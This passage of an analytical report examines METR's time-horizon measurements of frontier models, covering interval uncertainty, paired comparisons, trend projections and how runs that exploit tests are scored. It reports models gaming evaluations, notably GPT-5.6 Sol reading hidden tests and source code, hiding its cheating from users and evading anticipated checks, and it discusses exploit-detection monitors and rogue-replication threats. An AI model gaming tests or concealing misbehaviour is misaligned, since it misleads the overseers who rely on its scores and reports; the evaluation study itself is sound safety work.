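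Evidence for progress held up better. Cotra wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally, but she still raised her forecasts for 2026 because Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest software tasks at least once and four of them reliably. Solved tasks can show that an agent has done something earlier agents could not, even without a fitted curve. They are much less useful for judging whether a model is safe, because they don't show how much more it could do.

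### Why METR stopped at 16 hours

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR called measurements in this range unstable and gave no precise estimate, although its data file contains a point estimate of 17.4 hours.

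The model's horizon could well be shorter than 16 hours, even though the estimate is given as "at least 16 hours," because the lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours. Sixteen hours is the point beyond which METR stops trusting its own scale. Someone claiming progress based on this result should therefore quote 8.5 hours.

The upper end is even less useful here. Mythos Preview has longer horizons than Opus 4.6 at both success rates, yet its upper end is lower, at 55 hours against 60.6 in the current data file. A company that applied a 60-hour threshold mechanically would clear the stronger model and not the weaker one. The slopes of the fitted curves probably explain this. Each model's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.8 for Mythos Preview and 0.6 for Opus 4.6, and the point where a curve crosses 50 percent is less uncertain when the curve is steeper. Near the top of the suite, the upper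 end depends heavily on the shape of the curve, so METR had good reason not to highlight a figure.

METR added that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. That makes it useful for detecting a sudden jump in ability, but it can't support a claim that a model such as Mythos Preview falls below a threshold of 20 or 40 hours. Such a claim needs other evidence, and METR relied on other evidence in its verdict on the later Claude Mythos 5.

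### What gets lost when others quote the figures

Lee points out that people find the interval for Opus 4.6 on METR's chart by hovering over its dot. They first see a dot above the trend line, at twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee thinks the chart has done much to make progress seem to be accelerating, and that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

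Press coverage of Opus 4.5 shows how a qualification can change on its way to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put the point estimate in its headline. The article also gave the 80% horizon, which was 27 minutes at the time, and reported that METR considered the upper limit of over 20 hours likely to be noise from limited data. METR had actually said that it doubted the high figure because of other evidence, but that its test suite could not rule it out. A company that repeated the word "noise" in a safety argument would be treating a limitation of the test as evidence about the model.

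Cotra gave the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 with its interval and her reasons for distrusting it. Her readers could see that the figure was compatible with the model having crossed a 40-hour threshold, which "12 hours" alone would not have shown them.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Some critics argue that METR's intervals are too wide to tell models apart. The intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap, although programmers found the later model clearly better. Others object that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR has published descriptions of the kinds of tasks involved, so a developer could train on similar ones, even unintentionally, and its model's measured horizon could lengthen if the model passed just one or two more tasks.

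The objection about training is serious, and the interval doesn't account for it. If a company has trained its model on this kind of task, the whole interval shifts up, including the lower end. METR concedes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, which makes it hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well models do real work. This error matters most for claims of progress. When evaluators are deciding whether to rule out a dangerous capability, it pushes them towards caution, because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

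The argument from overlap is weaker because it depends on treating the two intervals as if METR had tested the models on unrelated sets of tasks. Much of each interval's width comes from uncertainty about which tasks ended up in the suite, and all the models face largely the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy is easy for all of them. METR described the errors in different models' horizons as "highly correlated". When METR left out the seven flawed tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28 percent, so the comparison between them barely changed.

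A small invented example shows what a comparison of two intervals misses. Models A and B each attempt the same 40 tasks once. A passes 20 and B passes 26. Calculated separately, A's success rate is 50 percent, with an interval of roughly 35 to 65 percent, and B's is 65 percent, with an interval of roughly 50 to 80. The intervals overlap, and they would be the same in both of the following cases:

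- B passes every task that A passes, and six more. If the models were equally able, each of those six tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, and all six would favour the same model only about once in 32 times. This is fairly good evidence that B is better.
- B passes 16 tasks that A fails, and A passes 10 that B fails. Two equally able models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three, so there is little evidence of a difference.

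In a paired comparison, the evaluator checks task by task whether the differences consistently favour one side. METR used one when it moved its tests from Vivaria to Inspect. For each model, it took the difference in success rate on every task and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria (49 to 171) and 78 minutes on Inspect (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but the paired test found a significant difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap was larger, at 122 minutes against 164, but the test found no significant difference.

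METR compared one model on two systems there, but the method works equally well for comparing two models. For time horizons, the computer would draw one random set of tasks, calculate both models' horizons on it, record the ratio of the first to the second, and repeat. If the middle 95 percent of the ratios all lie above one, the first model has the longer horizon, however much the separate intervals overlap. This comparison can't be made from METR's published intervals, because METR runs the bootstrap independently for each model. But METR publishes its raw data, so outsiders could do the calculation.

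Pairing doesn't make every comparison reliable. METR describes the error in comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller" than the error in a single horizon, and considers it pointless to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last one. The critics are therefore right about models with similar horizons, but overlapping intervals are a poor reason to call two models equal when one's horizon is several times the other's.

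Pairing also doesn't help with an absolute threshold. When METR compares two models on the same tasks, the luck of the task choice largely cancels out, but when it compares one model with a threshold of 40 hours, the full error remains. An evaluator may therefore be able to show that a model is better than its predecessor but not that it is below the threshold. A safety argument can avoid part of this difficulty by making a relative claim, for example that a new model is only slightly more capable than one already in wide use without serious harm. METR partly did this in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5.

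### What a usable report would state

A developer and an outside evaluator can draw the same conclusion from a horizon only if the report settles choices that the interval leaves open. The report should state the success rate used for the horizon, and the threshold should use the same rate. It should also state the chance of wrongly clearing a model that the company is willing to accept, which the company should choose before it sees the results. Readers also need to know how many tasks are at least as long as the threshold, how many of those people have been timed on, and how the evaluators counted exploit runs, which greatly changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

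An evaluator who sets aside one end of the interval should name the outside evidence for doing so and the result that would prove the decision wrong. A claim of progress should include a paired comparison with the earlier model.

For Opus 4.6 and the hypothetical 40-hour threshold, an honest report might read: "Our suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it cannot show that the model is below the threshold. We accept at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model, and we roughly estimate that chance at 8 percent here. We are therefore applying the safeguards until we have tested the model on ten tasks of 40 hours or more."

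Timing programmers on those ten tasks would not be very expensive. According to Lee, METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so having four people spend 40 hours on each task would cost about $80,000. Designing the tasks would cost more. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks that last several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs, but a 40-hour task takes only one working week, which is much easier to arrange.

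## Does a run that exploits the test count as a success?

Evaluators have to decide how to count runs that exploit the test, which METR calls cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% time horizon was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that decision. None of the changes to the curve or the task list that METR tried on Claude Opus 4.6 in March had nearly as large an effect.

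METR gives two examples from Sol's runs. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

Tests of agents are especially open to exploits. A model that answers multiple-choice questions can only pick an answer, but an agent can write and run code, and sometimes use the internet. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that these tools create many new ways to solve a task that its designers did not intend. Evaluators can close the loopholes they know about, and METR closed some when it revised its suite in January 2026, but Sol's exploits occurred on the revised suite.

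It can be hard to tell an exploit from a clever solution. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a test in which the model had to help a customer while following a policy against certain modifications. The grading rubric required a flat refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole that let it help the customer, and the benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic described the behaviour as the kind of creative problem solving that its testers and customers had reported. It also found that the behaviour went away once the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a modification, including indirect ones. According to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR re-scores a run only when the cheating is unambiguous and made the attempt look successful. This rule avoids most such arguments.

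### How evaluators find exploit runs

A scoring program can't detect a successful exploit, because a successful exploit is one the program accepts. Someone has to look at what the model did. In 2025 METR used simple automated checks of models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, to find and catalogue exploits in its own tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the AI systems were aware that this behaviour went against users' intentions and did it anyway, which makes it harder to excuse the runs as misreadings of unclear instructions. The same kind of review found many cases of cheating by GPT-5.

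By November 2025, METR was using both an AI monitor and human reviewers to find exploits. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible exploits. The reviewers read the flagged runs and confirmed 14, so nearly half of the flags were false alarms. METR changed those 14 runs, about 4 percent of the total, from passes to failures.

The monitor had caught 95 percent of a set of known exploits by other models. At that rate, 14 confirmed exploits would suggest that it missed about one. But METR could only check the monitor against exploits that someone had already noticed, and a new model may use unfamiliar ones. Any exploit the monitor misses is counted as a success, even by an evaluator who counts exploits as failures.

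Detecting exploits also depends on access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Sol would often downplay or omit its cheating strategies in its summaries for the user, even though it described them as cheating in its reasoning. METR had Sol's raw reasoning. An evaluator without it would probably catch fewer exploits and so measure a longer horizon for the same model.

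METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. But in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12 percent of samples, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The institute could see full reasoning only for Sol, so the true gap may be larger. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the tests were different and METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate measured in one test may therefore not carry over to another.

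### Three scores from the same eight runs

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and uses an exploit twice.

| Treatment of the exploit runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Discard them | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Count them as successes | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |

The evaluator would like to know how often the model would have succeeded if the exploit had not been available. Let *s* be the number of honest successes, *f* the honest failures and *e* the exploit runs. Let *q* be the share of exploit runs that would have ended in an honest success with the hole closed. The success rate without exploits is then:

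$$\frac{s + qe}{s + f + e}$$

Counting exploits as failures assumes that *q* is zero, and counting them as successes assumes that it is one. Discarding them assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in its honest ones, which makes *q* one half in this example. Nobody has observed the real value of *q*, so the success rate without exploits could be anywhere from 37.5 to 62.5 percent.

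The scores also measure different things. Counting runs that exploit the test as failures shows how much the model achieves without exploits, given how often it uses them. Discarding those runs is an attempt to estimate what the model could do if evaluators blocked the exploits. Counting them as successes shows what it can achieve by any means in a test environment with the same flaws.

### What METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol

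METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in all three ways on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

| Treatment of the exploit runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. On the standard method, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. If every exploit counts as a success, Sol could do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. If runs with exploits are discarded, the upper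 end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

Transformer blames the cheating in its headline, but the suite's tasks were also too short for the model. The 270-hour figure is about nine times the length of the longest tasks, so it comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the data.

An invented model with only two lengths of task makes this easier to see. It attempts three-hour tasks 20 times and passes 16 times, with no exploits. It also attempts 24-hour tasks 20 times, with four honest passes, six honest failures and ten exploits. METR's formula then gives these horizons:

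| Treatment of the exploit runs | Success rate on 24-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% | about 8.5 hours |
| Discard them | 40% | about 15 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | about 630 hours |

In the first two rows, the model's success rate falls below 50 percent at a task length between 3 and 24 hours, so the data include the crossing point. In the last row, the rate is still 70 percent on the longest tasks. It drops only ten points as the tasks become eight times as long, and a curve that falls so slowly doesn't reach 50 percent until 630 hours. That figure shows only that the model passed most of the test's tasks when exploits count as successes.

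The measured horizon also depends on how many exploits the reviewers detect. If they had missed two of the ten, the success rate on long tasks would have been 30 percent instead of 20, and the horizon under the standard method would have risen from 8.5 hours to about 11.

### Why discarding runs loses the long tasks

METR found that excluding Sol's suspect runs left no data for several informative long tasks, because a task drops out of the calculation when all six of its runs are exploits.

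Losing a five-minute task would hardly matter, because a strong model passes nearly all of them, so they add little information about its limit. The limit shows in the tasks that the model sometimes fails. For a model like Sol, those are mostly the long ones, and the suite has few of them, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. If the invented model had used exploits in all 20 of its long runs, the evaluator would have only the three-hour tasks left, with an 80 percent success rate and no indication of the task length at which that rate starts to fall.

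Discarding runs can also bias the result unless exploits occur at random. A model may use them mainly when it is stuck. In that case, most of the discarded runs would otherwise have failed, and the remaining ones would make the model look better than it is. Some evidence points this way. The UK institute built a machine-learning test, ImpossibleMLEBench, with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores, and OpenAI reports that Sol cheated there and sometimes took steps to avoid the checks it anticipated. Where honest success is impossible, *q* is zero. But METR's tasks are solvable, and on some of them the exploit may have been the quickest route to an answer the model could have reached honestly.

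Discarding runs that exploit the test would also mean that a model faces no penalty when it is caught cheating. A model with three honest passes and five honest failures scores 37.5 percent. If it had used detected exploits in two of the five failed runs, discarding those two would raise its score to 50 percent.

### The gap in earlier models

The two scorings differed much less for earlier OpenAI models. According to METR, counting exploits as failures lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of its interval from 10 hours to 6.

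The only figures for GPT-5.4 come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which gives about 5.7 hours if exploits count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. These figures deserve some caution because the article is labeled "AI-Generated" and relies on results that an unnamed observer shared. The update log on METR's chart page shows that METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026, but it gives no hours. The article also describes the time horizon as how long a model can work alone before its performance degrades, a misreading that METR corrects on its chart page.

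| Model | Exploits as failures | Exploits as successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | about 2.75 hours | about 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026, second-hand) | about 5.7 hours | about 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 11.3 hours | more than 270 hours | more than 24 |

Sol cheated unusually often, but the ratio also grows as a model nears the top of the suite, where each extra pass moves the horizon further, so we can't conclude that cheating became 17 times as common in seven months. The same share of exploits in a weaker model's runs would have made a much smaller difference. METR (2026) had warned in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated. The far longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should help, provided that models can't exploit them as easily.

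Smith notes that 13 hours would put GPT-5.4 just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. But this comparison counts exploits as successes for GPT-5.4 and uses the standard score for Opus 4.6. Evaluators can rank models under either rule if they apply it to all of them, but Smith gives no figure for Opus 4.6 with exploits counted as successes. Smith also calls the higher score a benchmark failure, not a gain in capability. That may be mostly right, but it assumes that GPT-5.4 couldn't have completed any of the exploited tasks without exploits.

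### Which score says most about risk

METR defends its standard method as fair. It believed that the 14 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were unambiguous cheating and that it was therefore right to disqualify them. A stronger argument applies when the worry is AI research automation. New research has no hidden answer file. An agent that copies the expected result has produced nothing a laboratory could use, and staff who rely on its work have to spend time discovering this. On this view, a pass rate that includes exploits greatly overstates how much research a company could hand over to the model.

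A safety claim needs an upper limit on a model's ability, but counting exploits as failures tends to give a lower limit. A model that could solve 20 tasks honestly but takes a shortcut in ten of them gets credit for only ten. If its developer then trained it to stop cheating, or wrote clearer instructions, its measured time horizon could jump although the model had learned nothing new about the tasks. A company that had relied on the earlier figure would have underestimated the model's ability.

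If a model stays below a threshold even when exploits count as successes, the dispute over scoring doesn't affect the verdict. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR counted all successful exploits as passes and removed the seven tasks it considered flawed, which gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR wrote that this "still seems far from concerning." For Sol, counting exploits as successes gives a horizon of more than 270 hours, so METR could not take the same reassurance from it and relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

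Some exploits also involve skills that are dangerous in themselves. In one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tasks, which was impossible to solve, Sol used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service and set off a security alert in the institute's systems. Besides research automation, METR worries about rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to operate without humans and avoids shutdown. Finding routes that a system's owners did not intend would help an AI do this. A score that counts every exploit as a failure does not reflect that ability.

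A time horizon is a poor measure of hacking skill because it credits a model that exploits the test with the length of the honest task. If a person needs 20 hours to write a program but ten minutes to find the file with the answer, a model that finds the file gets credit for 20 hours of work. The 270 hours therefore measure Sol's hacking ability no better than its ability to write software. Tests designed for hacking measure that skill better, and exploit runs are worth reporting separately, with a description of what the model did.

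Discarding the runs is most useful when exploits are rare and spread over many tasks, because it then neither penalises nor rewards behaviour that the evaluator can't interpret. Sol's exploits were common and affected the long tasks, so the 71 hours is the least informative of METR's figures. It lies above the upper end of the interval from METR's standard method.

An evaluator could also measure *q* instead of guessing it, by closing the loophole, stating plainly which methods are forbidden, and rerunning the exploited tasks. If three of the invented model's ten exploit runs became honest passes, its success rate on 24-hour tasks would be 35 percent and its horizon about 12.6 hours. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that clearer wording sometimes works. However, staff must repair each task, and the model may find another loophole.

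### How the developers score exploit runs

OpenAI follows the same rule as METR in at least one of its own tests. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model has five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open-weight language model. A score of zero means the small model got no better, and a score of one means it matched a version tuned to follow instructions. A language model judge checks for invalid strategies, such as training on the test questions, and, according to OpenAI, gives zero to any trial it classifies as cheating.

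This may be harsher than METR's practice. As OpenAI describes the test, the judge assigns the zero itself, whereas METR's reviewers rejected nearly half of their monitor's flags. If OpenAI's judge made as many mistakes and nobody corrected them, the company would understate its model's ability. OpenAI also describes a milder problem, which it does not call cheating. At high reasoning effort, models sometimes optimise too narrowly for the evaluation, which lowers their scores even without a penalty from the judge.

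Anthropic's handling of the Opus 4.5 loophole is harder to classify. The behaviour lowered the model's benchmark score, and Anthropic described it in the model card but presented it as a strength in its blog post. One customer-service test can't establish how Anthropic treats exploits in its research tests, and there is no comparable example from Google DeepMind, so ranking the three companies would be guesswork.

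Counting exploits as failures makes a safety verdict more lenient, because it lowers the measured capability. But this is also METR's own standard, so OpenAI's use of it in PostTrainBench Lite is not evidence that the company grades itself more gently than an outsider would. The rule is also a disadvantage for a company that wants to advertise a capable model. Under it, OpenAI could not have claimed that Sol had by far the longest time horizon on METR's chart.

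The two organisations differed more in how they presented the result. OpenAI's summary in the system card says that the measurement depends heavily on how evaluators detect and treat cheating, that Sol's detected cheating rate was unusually high, and that METR did not consider the result robust. The summary links to METR's report but gives none of the three horizons. "Unusually high" is also milder than METR's statement that the rate was higher than that of every public model it had tested with that scaffold.

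OpenAI could have made Sol look safer by quoting the 11.3-hour estimate, but it didn't. Still, someone who reads only the system card learns that the measurement failed but not how badly. An estimate that varied between 10 and 15 hours would matter little to a safety case, but one that varies between 11 and more than 270 hours makes the test almost useless.

OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour is also more favourable than METR's. The company believes the behaviour may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. Persistence is plausible, and OpenAI's internal tests also linked Sol's misbehaviour to it. Better instruction following is a strange explanation, because METR counted the runs as cheating partly for using forbidden strategies. METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's "overt undesirable propensities", though it was somewhat reassured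 that OpenAI had detected and shared such problems.

OpenAI did publish unflattering evidence of its own. Transformer points to a simulation based on coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, in which Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about one task in 400. This low rate measures something different from METR's high cheating rate because it comes from ordinary work with no score to inflate, so neither rate shows how often Sol misbehaves in the other setting.

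## Should a verdict cover today's model or where the trend leads?

OpenAI's system card and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol both assess a model that OpenAI had finished by June 2026. OpenAI's staff may have moved on to a stronger model before many people had read either document. Concluding that this model is below the threshold is much narrower than concluding that nothing the company is likely to build in the next six months will reach it. The wider conclusion also requires evidence about the pace of progress. METR began publishing wider conclusions of this kind in 2025, whereas a developer's system card normally assesses one model.

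### Why test results lag behind use

Testing a model just before release is early enough for some dangers, because customers can't misuse a model they don't have. But the danger from automating AI research starts when a company's own staff use the model to work on its successor, which may be well before release. METR gives this as its reason for focusing on development beyond the model it has tested.

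The result of a capability test may therefore change only after the danger has begun, and outside tests lag the most. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its time-horizon chart on 8 May. In August, METR still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

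In its projections, METR allows for the possibility that a company was using a similarly capable model internally 60 days before release. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon of such a company's best internal model is about 1.5 times that of its newest public model at release. Six months later, the best internal model's horizon is about 4.7 times that of the model the evaluator tested. With a doubling time of seven months, these figures are 1.2 and 2.2. A verdict with a threefold safety margin would therefore hold for six months at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

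A developer can shorten the lag by testing each model before staff start to use it. Outside evaluators need the company's permission to do the same.

### METR's verdicts on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. It concluded that AI research automation and rogue replication were very unlikely unless the trend broke dramatically or OpenAI made a risky change to how it built its models or what it let them do. This verdict also covered "further incremental development", which METR defined as gains no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. On the tasks METR used then, o3's horizon was about an hour and a half, so the verdict covered a further increase of roughly 50 percent.

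The definition was circular, as METR acknowledged in its next report, because it described future models by how much they improve. The verdict therefore amounted to little more than a claim that small improvements bring small risks. OpenAI could not have known whether the verdict covered its next model until it had trained and tested that model. METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, instead covered the following six months, provided that OpenAI made no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

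METR first checked that the model was on trend. Its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the values expected from doubling times of four and seven months.

To project the trend forward, METR calculated a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over recent years in each bootstrap round, then extended the horizon at that rate, counting from 60 days earlier. Its worst case, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, was about five times the measured horizon. Doubling the point estimate every seven months would have given between five and six hours, so more than half of the projected figure was an allowance for faster growth or for having underestimated the model's horizon.

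METR judged that at its upper limit of 20 hours, agents would probably still fail more than half the time on longer jobs, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. It expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter. It also expected agents to do worse on real work than on the tests. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A METR study in early 2025 had found little or no productivity gain from AI among experienced open-source developers, when models already had hour-long horizons. METR concluded that on-trend models were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold.

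Part of this argument relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify. OpenAI told METR that the model's abilities fitted the growth in its effective training compute, and it shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR also noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

Judging by public models, the forecast held for OpenAI. GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April 2026, had a horizon of about 5.7 hours by the second-hand figures, or about 13 hours with exploits counted as successes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February, and in March METR measured at least 16 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview. METR had projected only OpenAI's trend, so these results don't contradict its verdict. But a policymaker who took 13 hours as a limit for the whole industry would have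 been wrong within about four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in January.

Models have since passed the 20-hour limit too. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had argued that a 20-hour horizon was too short to be dangerous, but it had not specified what length would be dangerous. Its argument therefore doesn't cover a model with a 40-hour horizon, and an evaluator needs other grounds to clear one. METR was already using other grounds for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

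### What developers commit to

The rule-out verdict in a system card applies only to the versions of the named model that the company tested, not to the model it is training next. A developer could forecast better than METR because it knows its own training plans, but publishing a forecast would tell competitors something about those plans.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy looks ahead in one respect, because a forecast can trigger its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, if automation is a plausible cause. In a filing ahead of its share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. An outsider with enough access can measure the current pace, as METR did when it estimated Anthropic's acceleration factor,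 but has little way to check what the company expects.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of commitment, in which laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so lower is better. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

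Under such a limit, the company doesn't have to predict when its models will reach the line. It only has to stop there until it has met the condition. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is keen to work on shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build a much more capable model. METR's six-month verdicts address ability directly, but OpenAI made no promises based on them.

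### From 12 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, and a forecaster might ask when a model will have a 50% horizon of that length. If horizons double every *d* months, a trend that starts at *h* hours gets there after *m* months:

$$m = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{167}{h}\right)$$

Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, this takes 3.8 doublings. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the 95% interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, counting from the model's release in February 2026.

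| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 18 months (August 2027) | 35 months (January 2029) |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months (April 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months (July 2026) | 9 months (November 2026) |

At the faster rate, moving from one end of the interval to the other shifts the date by 13 months. Starting from 12 hours, switching from the faster rate to the slower one also shifts it by 13 months. If every figure in the table is possible, the date could fall anywhere in a range of two and a half years.

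If a developer and an outsider disagree only about the starting horizon, their dates will differ by the same number of months at every threshold, because the disagreement changes the number of doublings needed by the same amount whatever the threshold. If they disagree about the rate instead, the gap between their dates grows as the threshold gets more distant. Choosing between the two rates moves the date by six months for a 40-hour threshold and by 25 months for a 2,000-hour working year.

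Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks mainly affect the trend's starting point. A systematic error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered would move the projected dates by about four months at the faster rate. The small changes in doubling time in the same analysis would move the 14-month date by less than a month and a half.

Both dates in the table's last row for a model reaching a working month had passed by November 2026, when METR's figure for much newer models was only about a working week. It is therefore very unlikely that Opus 4.6 really had a 66-hour horizon in February. The slower rate also looks doubtful, because at that rate it would take a year to go from 12 hours to 40, and models got there within nine months. METR used a new set of tasks in November, so neither inference is exact.

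All of these dates also assume that, beyond 30 hours, multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor still makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian had no data to test this assumption.

### How the doubling time fell

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. That summer, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025. METR's larger suite of January 2026 gave 131 days for the period from 2023 onwards. According to Faisal, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, by November 2026. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time.

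These figures cover different periods and different tasks, so some of the fall may come from METR's choices. METR said in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included, and most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. Even so, the change is too large and steady to come from the tasks alone, since Redwood Research's figures show a marked fall on the old suite.

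Press reports have obscured the change. Faisal and Newsroom America describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. Readers would conclude that the pace had hardly changed since 2025, although the long-run estimate of the doubling time had almost halved.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

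Cotra's forecasts show how badly a careful person can underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because the trend might have accelerated, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. One more doubling would reach Cotra's median, with ten months of the year left.

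In early March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, although METR's staff might no longer be able to measure a horizon that long. The November figure of about a working week was well above the January median and close to the January 80th percentile, but less than half of the March forecast. January's forecast gave too little weight to the recent pace, while March's may have given too much to one surprising model whose estimate had a very wide interval. A safety verdict that depends on a six-month projection is open to both mistakes.

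### When the trend supports a lower reading

Projecting the trend usually makes a verdict stricter, because it adds future ability to what a model can do now, but it can also lower an estimate. METR could not determine GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon because of how exploit runs were treated, so it turned to benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. On that basis, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

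METR did not publish a calculation, but the figures in the table make the reasoning easy to follow. Starting from 12 hours in February, the trend reaches 18 to 26 hours by June, depending on the doubling time. A horizon of 270 hours would have put Sol more than three doublings above the faster line, or about a year ahead of the trend. It was much more likely that a nearly saturated test suite and an unusual amount of cheating had distorted the measurement.

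This is reasonable for one model, but an evaluator who did this every time would never detect a break in the trend, because a real break also first appears as a surprising result. METR needed evidence that did not depend on the horizon. The benchmark scores provided some, although they came from the developer.

At least one measurement now shows signs of a break in trend. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In its November 2025 verdict, METR assumed that no such break would happen, and February falls within the six months the verdict covered.

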